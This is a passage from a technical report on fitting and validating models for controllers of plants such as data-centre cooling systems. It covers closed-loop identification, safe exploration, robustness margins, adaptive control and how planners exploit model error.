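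A traditional test campaign changes one input at a time and can take several weeks, with an engineer in the control room for many of the shifts. Most plant owners already have years of recorded data, and fitting a model to that data takes very little time or labor.

### Why routine operating data can mislead

Routine records come from a plant under feedback, where the controller chose each input in response to the outputs. Consider a plant that follows

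y(k+1) = 0.9y(k) + 0.5u(k)

where y is the deviation from target, and suppose the existing controller applies u(k) = −y(k). Substituting gives y(k+1) = 0.4y(k). An engineer who fits y(k+1) = ay(k) + bu(k) to the records can recover only the combined factor a − b = 0.4. The true pair, 0.9 and 0.5, fits perfectly. So does the wrong pair, 0.5 and 0.1.

The mistake does no harm until someone uses the model to design a new controller. With the wrong pair, a feedback gain of 5 looks ideal because 0.5 − 0.1 × 5 = 0, so the deviation should vanish in one step. On the real plant, each step multiplies the deviation by 0.9 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.6. A deviation of 1 becomes −1.6, then 2.56, then −4.1, and after ten steps it is about 110 times its original size.

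More data of the same kind will not help. Random disturbances make y vary, but u still equals −y in every record, so the effects of y and u cannot be separated. Fitting software will still return an answer. A method that penalizes large coefficients, as many machine-learning methods do, would give a = 0.2 and b = −0.2, which has the wrong sign for the effect of the input. Testing the model on held-out records would not expose the error, because every pair with a − b = 0.4 predicts those records equally well.

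Real controllers have delays and limits, and operators sometimes intervene, so the ambiguity is rarely exact, but it can still leave the effect of an input poorly determined. Even when every variable has covered a wide range, some combinations may be missing. If the fans always run fast on hot days and slowly on cool ones, the archive contains no hot day with slow fans, and an energy-saving controller is likely to try that combination.

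### Adding a test signal

The engineer can remove the ambiguity by adding a small random signal r to the controller's output, so that u(k) = −y(k) + r(k). The plant then follows

y(k+1) = 0.4y(k) + 0.5r(k)

The coefficient of r gives b = 0.5, and since a − b = 0.4, a = 0.9. The feedback keeps working throughout. Temporarily changing the feedback gain would also work in this example. With u = −0.5y the combined factor is 0.65, and the equations a − b = 0.4 and a − 0.5b = 0.65 have only one solution.

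A larger test signal gives a more precise estimate but disturbs the plant more. Suppose random disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1 at each step and the signal r switches at random between +0.2 and −0.2. After 100 steps, the standard error of the estimate of b is 0.1/(0.2 × √100) = 0.05, which is small enough to distinguish 0.5 from 0.1 easily. During the test, the output's standard deviation is about 41 per cent larger. Halving the signal would disturb the plant less, but reaching the same precision would take 400 steps.

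Control engineers call an input persistently exciting if it varies in enough ways to determine all the model's parameters. A steady sine wave on one valve may be enough for a model with two parameters but not for one with twenty. When a plant has many inputs, their test signals must also differ from one another, or engineers cannot tell from the data which valve caused which effect.

### Exploring outwards from a known safe action

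A test signal can push the plant over a limit, and without a model the engineer cannot calculate how large a signal is safe. In *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017) propose a method for plants like Google's data centres. Exploration starts from one action that is known to be safe if held indefinitely. In a server hall, that means high fan speeds and plenty of chilled water, which is expensive but keeps the air cool.

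1. The controller applies random actions within a small range around the safe action. Experts must vouch for this initial range.
2. It fits a linear model to the results and calculates how far the true parameters could be from the fitted ones.
3. For a candidate wider range, it searches for the worst case, meaning the model within the error bound and the sequence of actions within the range that together bring the temperature closest to its limit or furthest over it.
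4. If even that case respects the limit at every step, it doubles the range and searches again. Once a range fails, it narrows the search to find the largest one that passes.
5. It explores the new range, refits the model and repeats the calculation with a smaller error bound.

For large samples, the parameter error is below

ε = σ√(dc / (nλ))

with a chosen probability. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, d the number of state variables, n the number of records and c a constant that depends on the confidence level. The remaining symbol, λ, measures how much the data vary in the direction in which they vary least. In the earlier example, where u always equals −y, λ is zero and there is no finite bound however large n becomes. With adequate excitation, four times as much data halves the bound.

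The search covers whole sequences of actions because an action can be safe for one step and still lead to a later violation. In an example from Lu and colleagues, one variable has a limit of 1. The first action leaves that variable at 0.25 but raises a second variable that has no limit. One step later, the limited variable reaches 1.125, whatever the controller does next.

They tested the method on a simulated fan coil, a unit that blows air over chilled-water pipes, using a modified version of a model from a Google cooling system. With a parameter error above 2.15 per cent, the search could verify only the original action as safe. Exploring from up to 14 overlapping safe ranges instead of one gave a lower error bound from the same amount of data. After 20,000 records, equivalent to almost seven days on one unit, the bound was 0.0224 with many ranges and 0.0305 with one. The bounds were four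 to five times the actual errors, which were 0.0045 and 0.0075.

The tests only checked that the expected temperature stayed within the limit, so random variation could still have carried the actual temperature over it. The search for the worst case is also approximate and may miss a dangerous combination. A plant owner would still need a margin below the limit and an independent cut-out.

Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, extend the idea to nonlinear plants with random disturbances. Their method tries the control whose effect is most uncertain, among those whose estimated probability of staying safe, minus a margin for error, is high enough. It needs an upper bound on how abruptly the plant's behaviour can change between similar controls. The safety guarantee fails if an engineer sets this bound too low, whereas setting it too high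 only slows learning. The method also has to return the plant to its starting conditions between trials, which may be possible in a server hall at night but not on a road network during the morning peak. The researchers tested the method on a simulated two-dimensional system.

### Three hours of exploration in a Google data centre

In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) used a simpler form of exploration on a large working server floor. Dozens of air-handling units, each with a fan and a chilled-water valve, cooled the floor. The existing controllers were PID controllers, a common type that responds to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Each regulated only its own unit, so some units could run at full capacity while others did little. A supervisory program used rules of thumb to rebalance them.

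The new controller used a linear ARX model with 30-second steps and a history of five steps. The model predicted air temperatures and the pressure difference between cold and hot aisles from fan speeds, valve positions, server power and the temperature of the incoming water. The researchers built the floor plan into the model. The temperature at one spot in a cold aisle could depend on at most the six nearest units, and parts of the floor with the same layout shared the same coefficients. Data from dozens of units therefore helped estimate the same few coefficients, which helps explain why three hours of data were enough.

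The controller began with a model that predicted no change. During exploration, every fan speed and valve position followed its own random walk. The researchers kept each one within a range that past operation suggested was safe and limited its change per step, partly to protect the hardware. Once the model was fitted, the controller used it to plan ahead every 30 seconds, under the same limits. Temperature and pressure had targets in the cost function but no hard limits, so the restricted range of actions was the main protection during the experiment.

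The researchers ran the same controller for about a day with each of three models to find out whether exploration mattered. They compared the models on a unitless weighted sum of squared fan and valve settings, where lower is better, using only data for which temperature and pressure were close to target.

| Data used to fit the model | Share of data close to target | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
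| 3 hours of random exploration | 85.8% | 110.2 |
| 1 week under the existing PID controllers | 77.2% | 117.9 |
| 3 hours under a controller that treated its latest fit as true | 87.9% | 140.4 |

The week of PID records was 56 times longer than the exploration but produced a worse model. Lazic and colleagues suggest this was because the PID controllers held the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above the incoming water temperature, so a model could learn that offset instead of the effect of the valves. Using the worse model raised cost by about 7 per cent and loosened control somewhat, a much milder effect than the divergence in the worked example.

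The controller that treated its latest fit as true is more worrying for an assessor, because feedback corrected the temperatures and only the energy and water use showed that the model was poor. It held its targets slightly better than the others, but cost 27 per cent more to run than the exploration model. Incoming water was somewhat warmer during its trial, but the controller was also the most expensive of the three in every band of water temperature and server load.

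The researchers also ran the exploration model for a day with the same temperature target as the PID controllers and compared the results with a week of PID control. The model's average cost was 116.7, against 142.2 for the PID controllers. With warm water and a high server load it cost 31 per cent less, but with cool water and a low load it cost 12 per cent more. The PID controllers tracked the temperature target more closely, though at higher pressure.

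These squared costs exaggerate the financial saving. In dollars, the new controller cost 6 per cent less to run than the PID controllers with the same temperature target, and about 9 per cent less when it regulated the cold aisles directly. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) cites the Google study for a cost reduction of 17.9 per cent, which matches the drop in the squared cost rather than the drop in dollars.

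The study is good evidence that a simple model and a few hours of deliberate variation are enough to control a complicated server floor. It is weaker evidence about the size of the saving, because each trial lasted about a day and Lazic and colleagues could not hold the weather or the server load constant. They call for longer experiments. The study also gives no basis for estimating the rate of dangerous failures. The controller kept updating its model in service whenever a prediction missed by more than two standard deviations. The scheme in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition would not allow this for a set-point controller at usage level C.

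### Cooling studies since then

Later work often reports larger savings, but much of it was not tested on a real plant. Jadhav and Liu mention one exception, a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues that reported energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent in a production data centre. It used offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on recorded data without trials on the plant. How well such a policy works depends on how much the recorded actions varied.

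*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials by Luo and colleagues in two commercial buildings, where a learned policy chose twelve set-points and switched equipment on and off. The survey stresses that these were field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that the controller was not simply predictive control.

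Jadhav and Liu studied Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. They built a physics-based simulation of its liquid cooling, calibrated it on 47,186 records from 2023, and calculated that better pump flows and water temperatures would save 27.8 per cent of the energy while staying within the equipment's rate limits. The optimiser and the savings calculation use the same equations, which the researchers present as an advantage because it keeps the two consistent. However, an error in those equations cannot show up as a lost saving, and *CAPE*'s tests of predictive vehicle controllers have the same limitation.

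In *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), the same two researchers fitted a model of the power used by Frontier's cooling and other supporting equipment. They counted any power above the model's prediction as waste, ignored any shortfall below it, and estimated about 85 megawatt-hours of waste a year. Most of that may be model error. The model's average error on test records was 0.026 megawatts. If errors of that size cancel out over the 49,869 ten-minute records, the ones where power exceeded the prediction add up to about 108 megawatt-hours.

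The study then replayed the year with slightly warmer supply water and lower flows, and estimated that up to 96 per cent of the excess was recoverable. It kept the return temperatures at their recorded values, although slower water comes back warmer from the same servers. Frontier's pumps had also run at roughly one flow in winter and another in summer, and the model's inputs included the month, so it had little basis for separating the effect of flow from that of the season. A short test with deliberately varied flows would be more convincing than more historical data. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that researchers across the field also rarely connect prediction accuracy to energy actually saved.

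### Checking the fit on held-out data

Engineers should test a fitted model on data not used to fit it before designing a controller around it. Jadhav and Liu randomly assigned 80 per cent of Frontier's records to training and tested on the rest. Most test records were therefore taken ten minutes before or after a training record, when the plant was in almost the same state. Their test shows how well the model fills gaps within 2023, but gives little evidence of how it would perform in a heatwave the following year. Holding out whole weeks, including some from each season, is a harder and more useful test. Some of those weeks should contain deliberate test signals.

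The engineer should test the model on predictions that reach as far ahead as the controller will plan. This means starting the model from a measured state, feeding in the recorded control actions and letting it run on its own predictions to the end of the horizon. If the controller will have only a forecast of the weather or the traffic, the test should use that forecast and not the values recorded later. Shorter predictions make a model look more accurate than it is over the full horizon. In the worked example, a model with 0.85 in place of 0.9, started from zero with a constant input of 1, agrees exactly with the plant after one step. After 20 steps the plant has reached 4.39 and the model predicts 3.20, which is 27 per cent too low. It also helps to compare the model with a forecast that nothing will change, which is hard to beat over 30 seconds and usually easy to beat over an hour.

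The residuals (the differences between measured and predicted values) should show no clear correlation with earlier inputs. If they do, the model has the effect of some input wrong. For the wrong pair in the worked example, 0.5 and 0.1, the residual is 0.4r(k) plus noise. With the test signal and noise assumed earlier, its correlation with r is about 0.6, whereas with 100 records chance would rarely produce more than 0.2. Without a test signal, the residual is only noise, so the wrong model passes the check. A correlation with an input from several steps earlier often means that the model is missing a delay. Correlations with later inputs are normal under feedback, because the controller reacts to whatever the model failed to predict. Engineers can repeat the check in service, but at this stage it takes only computing time.

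None of these tests covers conditions that are missing from the data, so the engineer needs to count the hours of data for each combination of conditions the controller might meet and actions it might choose. In Google's trials, the plotted water temperatures ranged from about 20 to 21 °C and server loads from about 65 to 85 per cent of the maximum. Lazic and colleagues acknowledge that rare conditions or gradual drift might require further exploration, which they did not study.

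Where the count is low, the engineer can sometimes schedule a test, such as running part of a hall at full load. Known physics can also extend a model somewhat beyond its data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations*, give the example of a fan, whose power rises with the cube of its speed. Only the coefficient has to be estimated from data, so measurements at a few speeds may determine the whole curve. Conditions that neither tests nor physics can cover belong outside the operating envelope, the range of plant conditions in which the controller is allowed to act.

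## Working out how much model error the feedback loop can tolerate

Even inside the operating envelope, a fitted model will be somewhat wrong, so the engineer has to work out how much error the feedback loop can tolerate. A plant may run well under a controller whose model gets the size of an effect wrong by a third, but the same plant can oscillate if the model omits a short delay.

Suppose a server hall is 2 °C too warm, and the model predicts that 20 points of extra fan speed will remove the excess. If the fans cool 30 per cent less than predicted, the hall is still 0.6 °C too warm after the first correction. The next two corrections leave 0.18 °C and then 0.05 °C. If the plant's true gain (its eventual response per unit of input) is k times the modelled gain, each correction multiplies the remaining error by 1 − k. At k = 1.9 the error changes sign each time and shrinks by only a tenth.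 At k = 2 it keeps changing sign but never shrinks, and at k = 2.5 it grows by half with every correction. If k is negative, the controller pushes the wrong way and the error grows.

Any k between 0 and 2 therefore brings the hall to its target. The modelled gain can be many times too high, but it must be more than half the true gain. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call this reduction of the effects of plant uncertainty a very important use of feedback. But the calculation assumes that the controller waits for each correction to take full effect. A faster controller acts on measurements that do not yet show the full effect of its last correction, so errors in the model's timing also matter.

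### The small-gain condition

Engineers handle timing by thinking of every signal as a sum of sine waves, from the slow daily rise and fall of the heat load to the flutter of a fan. A linear plant turns a sine wave at its input into a sine wave of the same frequency at its output, with a different size and a delay. Let P(ω) be the complex number that records both changes for the plant at frequency ω, and M(ω) the same for the model. The relative model error is

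E(ω) = (P(ω) − M(ω)) / M(ω)

Let T(ω) be the closed-loop response, meaning how strongly a wave in the target would appear in the output if the model were exact. The loop is stable on the real plant if

|E(ω)| × |T(ω)| < 1 at every frequency ω

At every frequency, the relative model error E times the closed-loop response T must stay below one. The model error creates an extra path around the loop, and a wave that travels this path comes back multiplied by E and T. If their product is below one, the wave shrinks with each trip and dies out.

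The controller follows slow changes in the target closely, so at low frequencies T is near 1 and the model's relative error has to stay below 100 per cent. At high frequencies a slow controller hardly responds, so T is small and the model may be wrong by several hundred per cent without causing instability. A designer can therefore make the loop tolerate more model error by slowing the controller down.

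The condition assumes that the plant and the controller are linear, that the loop is stable on the model, and that the plant has no instability that the model lacks. Stability on the model must cover the signals inside the loop as well as the output. In an example from *Robustness analysis for unstructured uncertainty*, an unstable part of the controller cancels against the plant on paper, so the output looks well behaved while the command to the actuator grows without limit.

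Meeting the condition guarantees only stability. With a product of 0.95, the loop can still oscillate for hours, so designers aim well below one. FBSwiki's *Robust Performance*, from the online companion to a control textbook by Åström and Murray, adds that feedback makes the disturbance response insensitive to changes in the plant only at frequencies where the loop strongly suppresses disturbances.

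### A delay of two minutes that becomes five

At full flow, water takes 2 minutes to travel from a chilled-water valve to a temperature sensor downstream. An engineer runs step tests at full flow and fits a first-order model with delay, in which the temperature stays constant for 2 minutes after the valve moves and then approaches its new value exponentially. At night the pumps run at 40 per cent of full flow, so the water takes 5 minutes to reach the sensor.

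The engineer uses an internal-model controller, which runs the model alongside the plant and feeds back only the difference between the measured and the predicted temperature. To choose the valve position, it inverts the model apart from the delay, which no controller can undo, and smooths the result with a filter of time λ. On the model, the closed-loop response has the size

|T(ω)| = 1 / √(1 + λ²ω²)

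The plant's own time constant has dropped out because the controller cancels it.

If only the gain is wrong, the relative error is k − 1 at every frequency. T is largest at the lowest frequencies, where it equals 1, so the condition becomes |k − 1| < 1. The true gain must therefore be above zero and below twice the modelled gain, whatever the value of λ, which matches the fan example. This condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. If the delay is correctly modelled as 2 minutes and λ is 3 minutes, the loop stays stable until the true gain is about four times the modelled gain.

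The loop cannot, however, tolerate a modelled gain with the wrong sign. If the true gain has the opposite sign, the relative error exceeds 100 per cent at the lowest frequencies, and the controller slowly drives the valve to the wrong end of its range whatever the value of λ. The fit to routine records in the previous section showed that this is a realistic mistake.

If the model is wrong only in its delay, by δ, the relative error has magnitude 2|sin(ωδ/2)|, which is never more than ωδ. The permitted error is √(1 + λ²ω²), which is always more than ωλ. The loop therefore tolerates the delay error if λ is at least as large as δ. Here the delay is 5 minutes instead of 2, so λ should be 3 minutes.

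A larger λ also slows the response. With a correct model, the temperature takes the delay plus about three times λ to cover 95 per cent of a change in target. The last column of the table shows what happens at night, when the delay is 5 minutes.

| Filter time λ | Time to cover 95% of a change, delay 2 minutes | Size of each swing relative to the one before, delay 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes | The swings grow |
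| 1 minute | 5 minutes | 85% |
| 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 37% |
| 3 minutes | 11 minutes | 17% |

With a λ of 1 minute the loop is stable at night, but an hour after a disturbance the swings are still more than half their original size. The exact stability limit is about 0.8 minutes, and the small-gain condition, evaluated without the shortcut above, holds from about 2.0 minutes. The simple rule therefore gives a λ nearly four times the exact limit. Much of that margin is useful because the loop performs badly near the limit.

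Errors in gain and delay also add up. If the true gain is 50 per cent higher than the model's and the true delay is 3 minutes longer, the condition requires a λ of at least about 2.9 minutes, so a λ of 3 minutes still passes. If the true gain is 60 per cent higher, a λ of 3 minutes just fails.

A lecture by Johansson in *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice* uses the same kind of plant, but its gain, time constant and delay can each be anywhere from 2 to 3. A model that sets all three to 2.5 is wrong by at most 20 per cent for very slow waves, but by up to 250 per cent for very fast ones. An internal-model controller with a λ of 0.5 meets the condition for every plant in this family. An engineer with a real plant can build such a family by fitting separate models to data from different weeks, seasons and load levels. The family will be too small if the plant does something that doesn't appear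 in those data.

### Models that look alike until the loop is closed

JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* compares two example plants from Åström and Murray's textbook. The first has a gain of 100 and a time constant of 1 second. The second is the same but with two extra lags of 0.025 seconds each. After a step in the input, both outputs rise to 100 along nearly the same curve, and with some measurement noise an engineer could hardly tell them apart. For any sine-wave input of amplitude 1, their outputs differ by less than 5, which is small compared with the 100 they reach after the step. But when the controller feeds back the full output, the first plant is stable and the second is unstable.

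The small-gain condition detects this problem. If the engineer uses the first plant as the model of the second, the product of relative error and closed-loop response peaks at about 1.03 near 45 radians per second, which exceeds the limit of 1. Reducing the feedback gain from 1 to 0.2 lowers the peak to about 0.58. JuliaControl reports that the second plant is then well damped and would stay stable if its gain quadrupled.

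In the other example, two plants behave very differently on their own but almost identically under full feedback. After a step input, the first plant's output levels out at 100, while the output of a third plant, which is unstable by itself, grows exponentially. Under full feedback, they settle at 0.99 and 1.01 times the target, with time constants of about a hundredth of a second. On any test of prediction, the second plant would look like a good model of the first and the third would look useless, so a designer who relied on such a test would choose the wrong model.

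Frank (2018), in *Control Theory Tutorial*, uses the same examples to argue for a measure of how variations in a plant affect the feedback loop. One such measure is the ν-gap, which runs from 0 to 1. It is 0.89 between the first and second plants and 0.02 between the first and third. A controller that stabilises the model with a certain margin, calculated on the same scale, also stabilises every plant whose ν-gap from the model is smaller than that margin. Unlike the small-gain condition above, the ν-gap can compare a stable plant with an unstable one. Lanzon, Engelken and colleagues explain that such gap measures are based on the differences that appear in closed loop.

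A model in a control loop therefore needs to be accurate near the frequencies where the controller stops following its target, and prediction accuracy alone is the wrong criterion for judging it. For the chilled-water loop with a λ of 3 minutes, these frequencies correspond to oscillations with a period of around 20 minutes. Accurate forecasts of the temperature 30 seconds ahead or of the month's energy use are little evidence that the model is accurate for such oscillations. If there is time for only one more plant test, it should vary the valve with a period of about 20 minutes.

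The traffic-signal comparison by Nguyen and colleagues suggested the same conclusion, although frequency analysis does not apply directly to a planner that chooses between discrete phases.

### Treating an estimated model as the truth

Many designers fit a model and then design the controller as if the model were exact, an approach called certainty equivalence. The resulting loss of performance is known most precisely for linear-quadratic control, where random disturbances act on a linear plant and the controller minimises the long-run average of a quadratic penalty, such as squared deviation from target plus squared control effort.

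Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, propose fitting the model, calculating a bound on its error, and then looking for a controller that performs well on every plant within that bound. They prove that the loss in performance, compared with the best controller for the true plant, grows at most in proportion to the error. In their simulations, designing for the fitted model alone frequently gave an unstable loop, even with abundant data, while their method found a stabilising controller after few observations.

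Dean and colleagues make assumptions that are hard to meet in infrastructure. They assume that the controller measures every state of the plant, that the disturbances are Gaussian, and that the engineer can run many independent experiments that all start from rest. Their guaranteed bounds are also loose. For a plant with three states and three inputs, and a test signal as strong as the disturbances, their formula guarantees with 95 per cent confidence after 10,000 experiments only that the error in the estimated effect of the inputs is below about 1.2, when the effects themselves might be around 1. They also estimate the error by refitting the model to many simulated data sets, which is more practical.

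Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, show that the simpler approach, certainty equivalence, does better than the careful method once the model is accurate enough. The bound on its extra control cost grows with the square of the parameter error. Four times as much data typically halves the error, which cuts the bound to a quarter with certainty equivalence and to a half with the careful method.

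The plant from the previous section, y(k+1) = 0.9y(k) + 0.5u(k) plus noise, shows the effect. The cost here is y² + u². If the model has 0.85 in place of 0.9, the controller's cost is 0.5 per cent above the minimum. If the model has 0.80, twice the error, the cost is 2.1 per cent above the minimum. Even the badly wrong pair of 0.5 and 0.1 gives a stable loop, though the cost is 91 per cent above the minimum. The same pair caused a runaway with a feedback gain of 5, but here the loop stays stable because the penalty on control effort keeps the gain low.

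The result holds only when the error is sufficiently small, and Mania and colleagues stress that guaranteeing stability requires a much smaller error for certainty equivalence than for the robust method. Their formula does not provide a usable threshold because it contains the fifteenth power of a number that is about 3.1 for the plant above, a factor of some 26 million. The formula therefore gives no guarantee for an error of 0.05, although direct calculation shows that such an error is harmless. Mania and colleagues note that they preferred a short expression to the tightest one.

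No single threshold for model error could work for all plants. Mania and colleagues compare a plant on which the input has a very small effect with one on which it has none. Their parameters are almost the same, but no controller can stabilise the second plant. A slightly larger error would reverse the sign of the input's effect. If an input's estimated effect is close to zero, the engineer should leave it out of the controller or test it with stronger signals.

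Limits on the inputs weaken the case further. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) considers a related simplification, replacing random disturbances with their average. With constraints, this remains optimal when the planner looks one step ahead, but over longer horizons the proof covers only some plant conditions.

### Optimal controllers with almost no margin

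A linear-quadratic controller that measures every state in continuous time has large stability margins. With a single input, the loop stays stable as long as the plant's gain is more than half the modelled gain. In infrastructure, many states are unmeasured, such as the vehicles between detectors or the temperature inside a wall, so the controller has to estimate them by running the model and correcting it with the available measurements.

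In 1978 John Doyle showed by a counterexample that the guarantee then disappears. His plant has two states, one input and one measurement, and the controller and estimator are both optimal for the model. Two design settings, the weight on deviations and the assumed strength of the disturbances, determine how aggressively they act. With both at 1, the loop becomes unstable if the true effect of the input exceeds the modelled one by 6 per cent. With both at 60, an excess of slightly more than 1 per cent is enough, and few engineers know the gain of a valve to within 1 per cent. Larger settings reduce the margin towards zero.

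Mania and colleagues extend their quadratic result to controllers with an estimator. They explain that this is compatible with Doyle's result because the tolerance in their theorem depends on the particular plant and design, whereas Doyle ruled out a margin that would hold for all of them. In his example, the permitted error is positive but very small. An assessor should therefore ask for the calculated margins of each finished design, since knowing that a controller is optimal is not enough to determine how much model error it can tolerate.

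### When the controller adapts

A designer might compensate for model error with an adaptive controller, which corrects itself in service. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved several adaptive control schemes stable, assuming that the designer knew an upper limit on the plant's complexity and knew one of its structural properties exactly. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) examined what happens when these assumptions fail slightly, as they do in every physical system.

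One simulation used a plant that was nominally first-order, with a time constant of 1 second, but also had some fast, well-damped dynamics that the designer had ignored. The control scheme compared the plant's output with that of an ideal system and changed each controller gain at a rate proportional to the difference multiplied by a measured signal. The loop became unstable when the target contained a sine wave of 16.1 radians per second, but a wave of 8 radians per second caused no trouble.

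Disturbances were worse. With a constant target of 2 and a disturbance of size 0.5 at 8 radians per second, the output settled into a small, steady oscillation that looked acceptable, but one of the gains slowly rose until the loop became unstable. This happened because a wave of the same frequency appears in both the error and the measured signal. If the two waves have amplitudes a and c and a phase difference φ, their product averages ½ac·cos φ, which the scheme keeps adding to the gain. A constant disturbance had the same result.

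This drift leads to failure because of the unmodelled dynamics. The first-order model is stable at any positive feedback gain, but the complete plant is stable only up to a gain of about 17. The simulation started at 0.65, which would have left a wide margin for a fixed controller, but the adaptation raised the gain until that margin was gone.

According to Rohrs and colleagues, a smaller disturbance only postpones the instability. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output, so halving that disturbance quadruples the time. A trial of a few days might therefore end well before the failure. They concluded that the existing schemes were unfit for practical use.

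Later researchers solved part of this problem. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues keep the adapting parameters inside a fixed boundary and prove robustness for linear plants with fully measured states. An MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, says that finding practically meaningful margins for adaptive systems remained an open problem long after the early 1980s, and offers a solution for the same type of linear plant. Neither result covers a neural network that retrains on a road network.

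The mechanism is still relevant to any controller that updates its model when its predictions are wrong. The error may come from a disturbance the model could never have learned anything about, in which case each update changes the parameters without improving them. A simple precaution is to set upper and lower limits on each parameter and check the small-gain condition at those limits before the controller goes into service.

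### What carries over to nonlinear networks

The central idea of the small-gain condition also applies to nonlinear systems. Rohrs and colleagues define the gain of a nonlinear component as the largest ratio of output signal size to input signal size, over all inputs and durations. If the gain of the model error times the gain of the closed loop is below one, the signals stay bounded. However, the check can no longer be done frequency by frequency. A single gain has to cover the worst possible signal, which makes the test much stricter, and this gain may be hard to calculate for a neural network.

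Engineers often approximate the plant instead with a linear model near each of several operating points and check the margins there. This reveals a delay that grows at low flow, or a valve that has twice the effect when nearly closed. Passing every check is good evidence that the plant is stable when it moves slowly around those points, but it can still become unstable when it moves quickly from one to another. For plants that do this, Drgoňa and colleagues discuss guarantees based on Lyapunov functions, which work like a measure of stored energy. If the designer can show that this measure always falls, the plant must settle.

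A gain that changes sign needs the most care. In a simple textbook model of a motorway, the flow in vehicles an hour is 100ρ(1 − ρ/120), where ρ is the number of vehicles per kilometre. Adding one vehicle per kilometre raises the flow by about 33 vehicles an hour when ρ is 40, but lowers it by about 33 when ρ is 80. A controller that regulates flow with a linear model fitted in light traffic would respond to the low flow in a jam by letting in more cars. The ramp-metering rule at the start of this report avoids this by regulating how much of the time vehicles cover the detector, which rises with density in both conditions. Choosing a measurement whose response never changes sign can help more than improving the model.

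The linear-quadratic results carry over least well to neural networks. Their proofs assume one fixed set of parameters with one bound on the error, whereas a neural network's error varies with plant conditions and may be largest where there were no data. The results still support the qualitative conclusion that halving a small model error near a stable operating point more than halves the loss.

Networks also contain many controllers. LibreTexts' *Stability Robustness Analysis* uses a plant with two separate errors to show that the basic condition can be very conservative, since it ignores where in the system each error enters. Checking each controller separately, by contrast, is too lenient. Suppose five cooling units share one hall. An engineer tests one unit while the others hold still, fits a correct model with a delay of 2 minutes, and gives all five the same internal-model controller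 with a λ of 3 minutes. When all five respond to the same temperature, the effect is five times what each controller's model predicts. These settings are stable only up to about four times the predicted effect, so the hall's temperature swings up and down by growing amounts, even though each unit passed its test with a correct model. Inverters that regulate the voltage of one shared line can fail in the same way. Engineers can prevent this by fitting the model with all the controllers acting together, or by using the combined gain of every unit that could respond.

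## Designing a predictive controller that allows for model error

The stability margins in the previous section suit controllers that respond to measurements by a fixed rule. A model predictive controller instead searches for the plan that performs best according to its model, and the search tends to find plans that perform worse in practice than the model predicts. The designer therefore has to allow for larger errors than those measured on the test records, by restricting the search, keeping the planned states some distance from the limits, or both.

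### How an optimiser exploits model error

Suppose a controller compares 100 plans that would each cost 100, and the model's errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The lowest predicted cost will be about 87 on average. With 10,000 plans, it drops to about 81. The model's predictions are right on average across all the plans but much too low for the one the controller picks. Real plans differ in their true costs, so a longer search also finds better ones, and it helps as long as those differences are large compared with the model's errors.

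The optimiser can also search outside the range of the training data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that world models are usually trained on records of competent behaviour, while the optimiser chooses whatever actions improve its objective, even if the records contain nothing similar.

In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on records of conventional controllers moving a simulated three-valve chemical reactor between random targets. They then used the network to plan an increase in production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour, a change the conventional controllers can make without trouble. The optimised plan moved the valves abruptly. When the researchers applied it without feedback, the reactor departed widely from the network's prediction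 and its pressure exceeded the limit of 300 kilopascals.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found that plans can get worse as the search gets longer. In one of their tasks, a simulated agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner draws 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. The researchers executed the current plan after every round on 148 problems. The share of plans that reached the goal was 56 per cent after 11 rounds and 39 per cent after 30. When the search was extended to 60 rounds, it fell to 28 per cent, although the predicted cost had kept falling. On 122 of the problems, the plan from at least one round reached the goal, but the plan from round 30 failed on 64 of those. The researchers could compare the successful and failing plans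 in 61 cases, and in all of them the model predicted a lower cost for the failing plan.

The effect varied across 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved on the way, and the other six lost 8 per cent or less. Bad data caused part of the trouble in the two-room task, where some recorded positions did not match the camera images. A model retrained on corrected positions reached 82 per cent. None of these tasks involves infrastructure, but the reactor example suggests that the effect can also occur in process plants.

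Researchers disagree about how well replanning compensates for model error. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a simulated swinging pendulum, and attributes this to a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step. Boney and colleagues argue that replanning can make matters worse, because each search starts from the previous solution, so the successive searches amount to one long search. Both effects are plausible, since new measurements correct the starting state but not the model.

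A better optimiser does not help with model error either. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) describes a planner that reports at each step whether its plan meets the safety constraints and the mathematical conditions for a local optimum. Younger points out that the planner enforces safety in the learned model rather than in the environment.

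### Accurate models with the wrong response

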